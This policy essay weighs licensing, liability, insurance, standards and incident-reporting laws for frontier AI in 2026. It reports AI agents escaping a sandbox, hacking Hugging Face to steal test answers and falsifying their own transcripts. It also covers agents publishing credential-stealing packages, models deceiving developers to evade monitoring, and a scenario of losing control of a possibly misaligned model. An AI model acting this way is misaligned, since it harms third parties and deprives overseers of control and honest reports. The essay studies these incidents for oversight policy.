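Over a long takeoff, a release licence has time to work, but the public gets each model later. How much the public loses depends on how fast AI is improving. At METR's late-2026 pace, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a 30-day wait means that the public uses models whose horizons are about 17% shorter than they would otherwise be, and a 90-day wait makes them about 43% shorter. The loss would be smaller in a truly gradual takeoff, since each month would bring less improvement. A 30-day wait keeps users about a month behind, and that lag doesn't grow unless the rule also slows research.

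A month's delay can matter a lot to people who defend computer systems, because attackers may have another model. The June order sensibly gives trusted partners access before the public. A licensing law could do the same, but officials would then choose the partners, giving them the kind of control over access that made Lutnick's list in June so uncomfortable.

Definitions go out of date faster than laws change. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say that DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, made this threshold more or less obsolete within months. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading reasoning system, though that figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set the threshold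 and keep revising it. But the sponsors of SB 1047 had started with a more flexible definition, and probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them.

Licensing each model is also difficult because developers change their models constantly. Under the EU's AI Act, it is often unclear whether a modified model is a new one with its own obligations. If every change needed approval, a company might leave a known fault unfixed to avoid another month's wait. If changes didn't need approval, a company could license a less capable version and improve it afterwards. Licensing the company, and requiring new tests only after a large jump in ability, would avoid some of these problems.

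Large companies might come to like the licence. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth for startups entering the frontier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold sits and who pays. Suppose a test costs $5 million and delays sales by a month. A company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice the fee, while a startup that has spent $100 million on its first large model would pay another 5% and wait a month for its first sale. Public funding would remove the fee but not the wait. Large companies' influence over the rules may be a more serious problem. An agency that keeps updating its tests will need advice, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. Khan proposes ordinary administrative procedure, with public notice, comment and stated reasons for each change, which is slow but suits a gradual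 takeoff well.

Despite these drawbacks, requiring approval lets officials learn by testing models. An agency that has examined forty models knows which tests predict trouble after release and which companies answer questions honestly. That knowledge would be valuable if the takeoff later sped up. However, most of it comes from access to the models, which a government can get without requiring companies to hold a licence.

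### Whether to license early

Winter and Bullock base their case against early licensing partly on that last point. They oppose a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which companies could develop only systems they had already shown to be safe, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote for home taping shortly before personal computers made it mostly irrelevant. Rules also tend to stay in place once an industry has organised around them. A democracy that holds back its own developers doesn't stop research in authoritarian states, and it might lose benefits as large as the risks, including AI that could help prevent a pandemic or a war.

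They would write strict rules only when the evidence justified them. They also think licensing is unlikely to pass soon, and that even its supporters should therefore back preparations such as testing and reporting in the meantime.

People who want mandatory review reply that companies will take part in a voluntary scheme only until it becomes expensive. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the June order but asked Congress to make the review compulsory, because it expects developers to cut corners. The strongest argument for mandatory review is that voluntary access leaves the public at risk while officials work out whether a model is dangerous, whereas a licence makes the developer bear the cost of waiting. The developer also has the best information and the most money to settle the matter quickly. Supporters can add that the informal pressure of 2026 was already a kind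 of licensing, and that companies would be better off with published criteria and a right of appeal.

That last argument is good but limited, since a statute with criteria could also cover access alone. The burden of delay is harder to answer, and here the two sides mostly disagree about how much warning there will be. Winter and Bullock's plan works if clear evidence of danger arrives well before the danger itself. They note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. If a licensing law needs three years for the campaign, the vote and the rules, waiting for evidence is safe only if the evidence comes at least three years before the danger, or if Congress has already given an agency the power to act on it. Winter and Bullock's essay appeared in April 2026, before that summer's break-ins, and supporters of licensing could fairly ask whether those break-ins are enough evidence to act.

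A release licence still looks like a poor first demand for a small group worried about sudden takeoff. It would be one of the hardest measures to get through Congress, and it could miss the models that matter most. Requiring developers to give officials access to models from the start of internal use would cause less delay than a licence and let officials examine the right models. It would also train the examiners that any later licence would need. If the testers found something alarming, though, they would have to rely on the stop order.

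## Can the threat of lawsuits restrain developers?

The threat of lawsuits can partly restrain developers. A company that expects to pay for the damage its AI does has a reason to prevent that damage long before any judge rules. But the threat works best when the harm is moderate, the victims can show who caused it, and the company can afford to pay. The disasters that people fear most from a sudden takeoff could meet none of these conditions.

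*Liability* is a legal responsibility to pay for harm. Most of the relevant rules belong to *tort law*, under which injured people can sue whoever injured them, even without a contract between them. Licensing requires officials to judge a model before release, whereas liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which knows the model best, and makes it pay for harm afterwards.

### What the threat is worth

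A developer takes a precaution when it costs less than the damages the developer can expect to avoid. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety fix costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. If the developer would be liable for the full loss, the fix reduces its expected damages by $20 million, so it has a financial reason to make the fix.

| Situation | Expected damages without the fix | With the fix | Saving | Is the $10 million fix worth buying? |
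|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would pay in full | $25 million | $5 million | $20 million | Yes |
| The developer owns only $100 million | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million | No |
| Victims can prove the cause one time in four | $6.25 million | $1.25 million | $5 million | No |
| No court survives to hear the case | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The fix is equally good for the public in the first three rows and probably far more valuable in the fourth, but the developer's incentive to make it changes. The problem in the second row also applies to large companies, because the harm can grow too. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $50 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear 2% of the loss.

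How much lawsuits restrain developers also depends on the legal standard. Under *negligence*, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Skipping a $10 million fix that would prevent $20 million of expected harm looks unreasonable, so a court might well make the developer pay. But a developer that installed the fix would owe nothing if the accident happened anyway. With frontier AI, victims may also struggle to name the precaution the developer should have taken, since even the researchers may not know what would have worked.

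Under *strict liability*, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI in much the same way. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require. They would also have to consider whether a model is worth building at all, because they would be liable for any harm their precautions failed to prevent.

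A *statutory duty of care* is an obligation that a legislature writes into law to take reasonable precautions. If the law allows it, an official can enforce this duty before anyone gets hurt, but that requires an agency that can tell reasonable precautions from unreasonable ones.

### Charging for the disaster that hasn't happened

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the best-known plan for the last row of the table. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so ordinary damages leave out most of the risk. He would cover it through *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If a model caused a smaller harm in a way that showed it might have caused an uninsurable one, the developer would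 pay for the larger risk too.

In a hypothetical example, a release carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. There is also a 10% chance that the model first does something similar on a small scale, such as copying itself out of a hospital's network and causing $20 million of damage. If a court would then award $1 billion in punitive damages, the developer faces a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, or an expected cost of $100 million. This equals the expected harm to everyone else from the catastrophe.

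Weil's own summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two obstacles in current US law: victims have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. The award in the example is fifty times the hospital's loss, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards much above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000, the same calculation would produce an award of $100 billion, which many developers couldn't pay.

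The plan also depends on smaller cases coming first. The hospital doesn't need to have sued already, because a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to be careful. But if a model would behave well until it could do irreparable damage, the 10% falls towards zero and the expected bill falls with it. The same happens if a small case comes in time but the judgment comes too late. The break-ins of summer 2026 look like the cases Weil needs, because models did on a small scale what could be disastrous if more capable models did it. But somebody would still have to sue, and a company that a big AI developer has accidentally hacked may prefer a quiet settlement.

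Another problem, which Weil acknowledged in an online discussion, is that a developer could train away the small, embarrassing failures and leave the catastrophic risk about the same. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large one. That condition seems right, but it would be hard to litigate. In the hospital case, lawyers would argue over whether the developer should have blocked one network route, which would not reduce the larger danger, or changed how it trained the model.

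### What insurance adds

Compulsory insurance would solve the problem in the second row of the table. Suppose the company with $100 million has to buy $500 million of cover before launch. Ignoring the insurer's margin, a fair premium is $25 million without the fix and $5 million with it, so the company buys the fix. The company faces the cost of the risk before launch, rather than after an accident and a court ruling, and the insurer has its own money at stake when it inspects the model.

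Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which Weil would propose combining strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends a similar but narrower mix in *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, with strict liability for some harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. It adds that insurers would need new ways to estimate the risks.

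Insurers could take a while to price the risk of runaway models, because they have no long record of losses like the one they use for house fires. One flaw could also hurt every customer of a model on the same day, whereas most fires burn one house. Insurers might exclude the worst risks or refuse to cover a model at all. If the law made cover compulsory, a refusal would keep the model off the market, so the insurer would in effect be a private licensing office. Advocates would then have to decide whether the requirement should start at release or at internal use. In a sudden takeoff, a developer might replace a model two months into a twelve-month policy, leaving a premium based on the old model.

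### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, uses liability as its example of a policy that misses the main problem. The post sets out the method that its writers later used for *AI 2040*. At each step of the imagined future, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their own interests.

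The exercise is meant to expose several kinds of weakness. Some proposals are "applause lights", agreeable phrases such as "democratic, multinational development" with no plan behind them. Others rely on a bad analogy. Retraining helped when machines replaced one kind of job, but an AI that can do all knowledge work might soon take the new jobs too. The goal "Beat China" leaves open what the winner does with a year's lead. Treaty plans often fail to account for each country looking for a way out. The method's inventors also used it to find a mistake in their own draft, in which the United States and China agreed to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it. They then added a crash programme to develop that technology.

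The liability example is set in 2027. OpenBrain, an invented American company, uses its unreleased model Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, but doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4. If it shuts Agent-4 down, its research becomes very slow and DeepCent takes the lead. According to the post, liability makes almost no difference at this point. It may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but a 2026 strict liability law doesn't resolve OpenBrain's dilemma.

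The AI Futures Project concedes that the answer would be different in other futures. If the main danger is people misusing AI, for example, courts may survive long enough to make OpenBrain pay for the risks it creates. The group also accepts that liability might solve one part of the problem alongside other policies. It mainly criticizes people who expect a race with misaligned AI and still recommend liability. To judge a modest policy, it suggests imagining a future in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that future is and how much it differs from the one the writer expects.

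Writing stories has four drawbacks, according to the post. Readers can get stuck on details because a story doesn't show which parts its writer is sure of. A busy official can take in a list of principles faster than a story. Writing a story can make its author overconfident about steps the author skipped. Perhaps the biggest drawback is that people anchor on one future when even their best guess may be unlikely, so the group recommends writing many stories. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a policy is good. One reader added that the equilibrium question doesn't work for leaders who act on ego or whim.

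### The case for an earlier effect

The OpenBrain example starts in the middle of the crisis, when it is too late for most policies. The best reply is that liability acts years earlier, by influencing what investors fund and insurers cover. This fits Weil's argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. He rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

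The same story could start in January 2026 with a law that combines strict liability with compulsory insurance for models used in AI research. OpenBrain's insurer won't cover an earlier model, Agent-3, without evidence that the model is honest with its supervisors, so OpenBrain assigns some of its best researchers to work on this. By 2027 it has better tests and finds out whether it can trust Agent-4. Liability still doesn't resolve the dilemma in the crisis, but OpenBrain knows more when the crisis begins.

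That future could happen, but only if the insurer can recognise good evidence of honesty and Congress extends the insurance requirement to internal use. DeepCent probably wouldn't have to buy the insurance, so six weeks of extra testing would use up most of a two-month lead over DeepCent.

Liability also deters investment less when the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a model costs $10 billion, would earn $12 billion, and has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the project wouldn't be worth funding if investors had to pay for all of it. But if the company owns only $50 billion, their expected loss from liability is $500 million, and they fund it. Liability alone would do little to discourage the projects with the worst possible outcomes. Compulsory insurance would do more, up to the amount the policy covers.

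### Character.AI as a test

The lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, are the most public test of liability so far. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families later sued too. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed without deciding whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle several of the cases. Fortune (2026) reported that they disclosed no terms and admitted no liability in the filings.

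Character.AI changed its product without losing a trial. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. The ban came in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and before any settlement. This supports the idea that fear of a judgment changes a company's behavior sooner than the judgment itself would. However, senators and regulators were pressing the company at the same time, so the ban can't be credited to the lawsuits alone. Negligence law had also existed for as long as the company had, and it hadn't led to the ban before children died.

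Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but the lawsuits probably weren't the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, so the company would have lost money even without the lawsuits. However, it told the court that potential litigation costs contributed to the bankruptcy, and the threat of more suits probably made it harder to raise money.

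The bankruptcy is more useful as evidence of what victims can collect. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a December auction found a buyer for the platform at just over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The cash part of the platform bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

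The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The platform can then continue under a new owner, while people with claims against the old company seek payment from the sale money. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first. If $45 million came in, $20 million went to those, and the remaining creditors were owed $75 million, each would get a third of what they were owed, so a family with a $6 million claim would receive $2 million. The $20 million and $75 million figures are invented, and the court papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't address how the lawsuits will be treated.

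Families who could also sue Google were in a better position, because Google can pay. This is a reason to let victims sue the larger companies that fund or supply a small developer. The timing of payments to a developer's shareholders also matters, because they can leave less money for victims to recover. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion for a licence, and much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders.

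Garcia's case settled nearly two years after Setzer's death, without a judgment. Federal civil cases that go to trial typically take about three years from filing, and an appeal can add most of another year. If a plaintiff sues eight months after the harm, as Garcia did, a final judgment after appeal comes roughly four and a half years after the harm. Large punitive awards can take much longer to resolve. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut the sum to about $500 million in 2008.

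A six-year takeoff leaves time for perhaps one round of judgments on harms from its first year. Garcia's case took seven months to reach its first important ruling, so a six-month takeoff would be over before a similar case got that far. Other developers learn even more slowly from cases that end in secret settlements, because they never find out how much the defendant paid. A lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* expects that a ruling holding an AI company directly liable would encourage more suits, but the Character.AI settlements avoided such a ruling.

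### The law at the end of 2026

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The same year Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish enough about how the models work. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

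Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators wanted both the power to block a release and a duty of care, under which companies would design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), said the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for proof of reasonable steps and send in government auditors. The duty would therefore apply before an accident, which is an advantage in a sudden takeoff. But Rozen could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, and even before the talks stalled, President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

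States have kept more room to act, partly because Congress amended Trump's 2025 budget bill before the final vote to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that develops or uses an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

An advocacy group that wants a federal duty of care should check whether a clause overriding state law, like the one in the Senate draft, would still allow ordinary lawsuits. The families' claims against Character.AI included negligence and wrongful death, which mostly come from state law. A broad enough clause could block such claims for catastrophic harms and replace them with a duty that only the Commerce Secretary can enforce.

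## Do standards and incident reports arrive in time to matter?

Incident reports could arrive in time, but the laws of 2026 do little to make that happen. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the public first heard about the attack from the victim, and state reporting laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. Standards are much slower. The European Commission asked for a set of AI standards in May 2023, and companies may not have to meet the rules those standards support until December 2027.

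### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A *technical standard* is a published account of how to do something properly, detailed enough for an outsider to check whether a company has done it. Most standards come from committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Most committee members are specialists whose employers pay for their time, which gives large companies an advantage.

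A standard is voluntary until something else gives it force, such as a law or contract that refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators must presume that a company meets its legal duty if it follows the matching *harmonised standard*, a standard that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires an ISO standard, a supplier that ignores it breaks the contract. A government can set such terms for its own purchases without passing a law.

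Courts may also use a standard that no law or contract mentions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says published best practices can help define the reasonable care that negligence law requires. If the accepted practice is to put two independent barriers between a hacking test and the internet, and a developer used only one, the victim's lawyer can show the judge a specific failure.

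CSET wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to develop such practices with companies and researchers. But CSET warns that a company may release a model that crosses an agreed risk limit because it expects a competitor to release a similar one anyway. This is most likely in a close race, when the limit would matter most.

### Europe's slow standards and its faster code

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed that deadline and did not put a draft out for public consultation until October 2025, when they released one on quality management. That month the two bodies also agreed on shortcuts, including skipping the final vote on a draft that had already won enough support, and hoped to finish by the end of 2026.

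The duties that depend on these standards were supposed to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates. Most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, would have until December 2027, and AI built into products like medical devices would have until August 2028.

The AI Act lets developers of frontier models rely on a code of practice until standards for those models exist. The Commission asked independent experts to write the code. They took comments from about a thousand participants and finished roughly ten weeks late.

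| | Harmonised standards for high-risk uses | Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| First deadline | April 2025 | May 2025 |
| First draft open to comment | October 2025 | November 2024 |
| Final text | Target: end of 2026 | July 2025 |
| Duties begin | December 2027 or later, on the new dates | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
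| From start to duties | About 55 months | About 10 months |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the standards have to specify exactly what thousands of companies must do, while the safety part of the code applies to a handful of companies with large legal departments. The experts could also settle a dispute themselves, whereas a standards committee has to seek consensus. Still, a government can evidently get a usable text in less than a year if it lets a small group write it.

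The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the code still matters because the Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories keep to it, and will trust them more than companies that haven't signed. Under the code, companies should also interpret each commitment according to its purpose, because AI changes so quickly. That should make it harder to argue that a new danger falls outside an old list.

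### What auditors would check

An audit compares a company's conduct with a written text, so it can't be much stricter than the text. Three states have laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In all three, the largest developers write the text themselves, as a published safety framework. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. A developer that promised very little in its framework could presumably pass that audit every year.

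The FRONTIER Act would give auditors more criteria to check developers against. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks would have to incorporate widely accepted national, international and industry practices, and meet minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write within 180 days. A voluntary standard could therefore become partly mandatory once the industry accepts it. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. The public would get a redacted copy of each audit report.

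Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, probably about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. The verifier's job is harder than the auditor's because it must assess whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. There is no agreed standard for this judgment, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The company also chooses its verifier, so it could look for a lenient one. The bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether the verifiers are still independent of the industry.

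California is moving in the same direction. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed legislation in September to certify independent verifiers and regulate AI auditors, and it directs state agencies to recommend changes to existing law. On 18 November the state released its next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would be a big change, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to keep commitments they wrote themselves.

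Newsom also wants agencies to start work on new AI rules before the legislature passes the laws they would implement (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). This is a promising way to shorten lead time. If a law takes 12 months to pass and its rules take 18 months to write, doing both at once saves a year. But Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor may drop the plan.

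Even a good annual audit would be poorly suited to a sudden takeoff, because an audit on a random date would have only an even chance of falling within one that lasted six months. A verifier with constant access would do better if it had enough staff to use that access.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The three state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically but differ on who receives the report and how quickly. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three laws as a single approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The state deadlines and fines below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the list of state agencies comes from KPMG.

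| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Must harm come first? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to police or a safety agency, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, in three of four categories | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | The same | $3 million for a repeat violation |
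| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours | The same | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Yes by the Act's wording, not always by the Commission's reading | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | No, for stolen weights or loss of control | $1 million per violation per day |

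Under the state laws, a developer must report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or gets hurt. Another category covers catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that under a law with such thresholds, officials learn little that they wouldn't already know. They have a point, since officials would hear about a billion-dollar disaster without a report.

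The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU's definition has a different flaw. Legislators wrote it for AI products with a specific use, then applied it unchanged to frontier models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The Commission's guidelines and the code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

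U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft of the FRONTIER Act, gave developers 15 days to report three kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, and a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. The bill introduced in July cut the deadline to 72 hours and added deception and actual catastrophes, but Trahan's summary does not list failed safeguards. Dropping them may be a mistake, because the jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to June's export controls was a failure of safeguards, and a report to Commerce might have prevented some of the confusion over what Anthropic knew.

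A November revision of the bill adds near misses and events that a developer should have known about. The second addition closes a loophole. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that monitors its models badly has less to report. LawAI proposes a similar fix for California, which would require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

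California and New York also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's version, which matches California's. Officials could learn something from these summaries about models that the public never sees. But the California law doesn't set a minimum for the assessments, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

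### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

In July OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, could hack. Arnold and Llerena recount that the researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the agents to a *sandbox*, a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. LawAI adds that about 1,200 agents were involved, that about 700 took part in the attack, and that some of them falsified their own transcripts.

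The incident was already under way when OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. Later that month, Arnold and Llerena listed how and when OpenAI detected the breach among the questions still open.

The value of a reporting deadline depends on that missing date. If OpenAI first discovered the incident on 9 July, a report under a 72-hour rule would have reached officials by 12 July, four days before Hugging Face's announcement. If it found out on 16 July, the deadline would have been 19 July, two days before OpenAI spoke publicly. In both cases, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen after OpenAI's public statement, too late to help.

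California probably couldn't have demanded a report, although its law was in force in July. New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027, and Illinois's legislature had only sent its bill to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Since nobody was hurt, only the deception category of California's law could have required OpenAI to report. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke what they did. But they doubt that a break-in with limited financial damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it isn't clear from public data whether the unreleased model was.

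OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks a duty to report follows more naturally from Sol's involvement than from the unreleased model's, because the AI Act clearly applies to models on the European market and less clearly to models a company uses only internally. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell the AI Office either.

The best example so far of what near-miss reporting could achieve is an earlier incident that OpenAI did not report to the AI Office. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. If OpenAI knew in May what its agents had done, a report to a competent regulator could have prompted questions about how it isolated them, two months before the next escape. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government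 health portal. Both incidents became public after the Hugging Face attack.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four more intrusions, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In its September assessment, Anthropic called this behaviour reckless but found no attempt at concealment, so the deception category in California's law probably doesn't apply. Unless someone was hurt, the law seems not to have required Anthropic to report any of the four.

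Under this rule, a developer may have to report a model that hides its break-in but not one that breaks in openly, which is odd. The rule also makes reporting depend on what the model intended, which is hard to establish without the investigation that a report should start. LawAI would replace the rule with a list of observable events, such as a model circumventing its controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm results. An engineer could check an incident against that list in a few minutes.

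### What happens to a report after it arrives

A California report has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. To judge how dangerous the Hugging Face incident was, officials would also need to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, which safeguards were off, and how hard the agents were to stop. The incident would suggest a careless company if weak agents were running in a badly built sandbox, but if the sandbox was excellent, the models were more capable than their developer thought.

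The Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't let the office require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or warn other developers about a reported flaw. The public gets an annual summary without details. LaRoche adds that the state laws don't specify what evidence a developer must keep. That could be a serious problem when agents falsify their transcripts, because investigators would need independent records, such as network traffic, to find out what happened. LawAI proposes requiring developers to keep evidence for five years and letting the state compel records and testimony.

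Reports also have to reach people who can use them. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using an existing financial regulation platform to share reports securely between states. This would cost little, but it would mostly connect offices that can't stop a model either.

The FRONTIER Act would improve reporting by sending reports to the department that could issue an emergency order. But as introduced, it gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents, no duty to pass an alarming report to the Secretary, and no budget. The bill would also override state reporting rules, so a weak federal office could replace several state ones. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue over violations, but they couldn't set stricter duties.

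A statute would at least make the office harder to abolish. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major hacks. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating a large Chinese intrusion into American phone networks.

The number of reports could also be a problem, especially if developers must report near misses. Suppose an office receives 200 reports a month, and two of them reveal a serious danger. On a first reading, its staff flag 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would flag about 12 reports a month, about ten of them false alarms. A few good investigators could check 12 reports, but an official who stopped a model whenever a report was flagged would be wrong about five times in six. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*,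 a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, count how to sort reports among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Reporting in a sudden takeoff

Incident reporting is usually grouped with the measures for gradual takeoff, because reports become useful as they accumulate. Aviation is the standard example. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally won't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers in Europe. Such a system takes years to earn the trust of the people who report to it.

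But a single report can also provide the warning that a stop order depends on. Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday that a research model has disabled its monitors. Under a 72-hour rule, the report arrives by Thursday. If an expert reads it on Friday and questions the engineers over the weekend, the Secretary could sign an order the following Monday. That takes a week, about a quarter of the time between models if a new one arrives every month. With a 15-day deadline, half the month would have passed before anyone outside the company saw the report.

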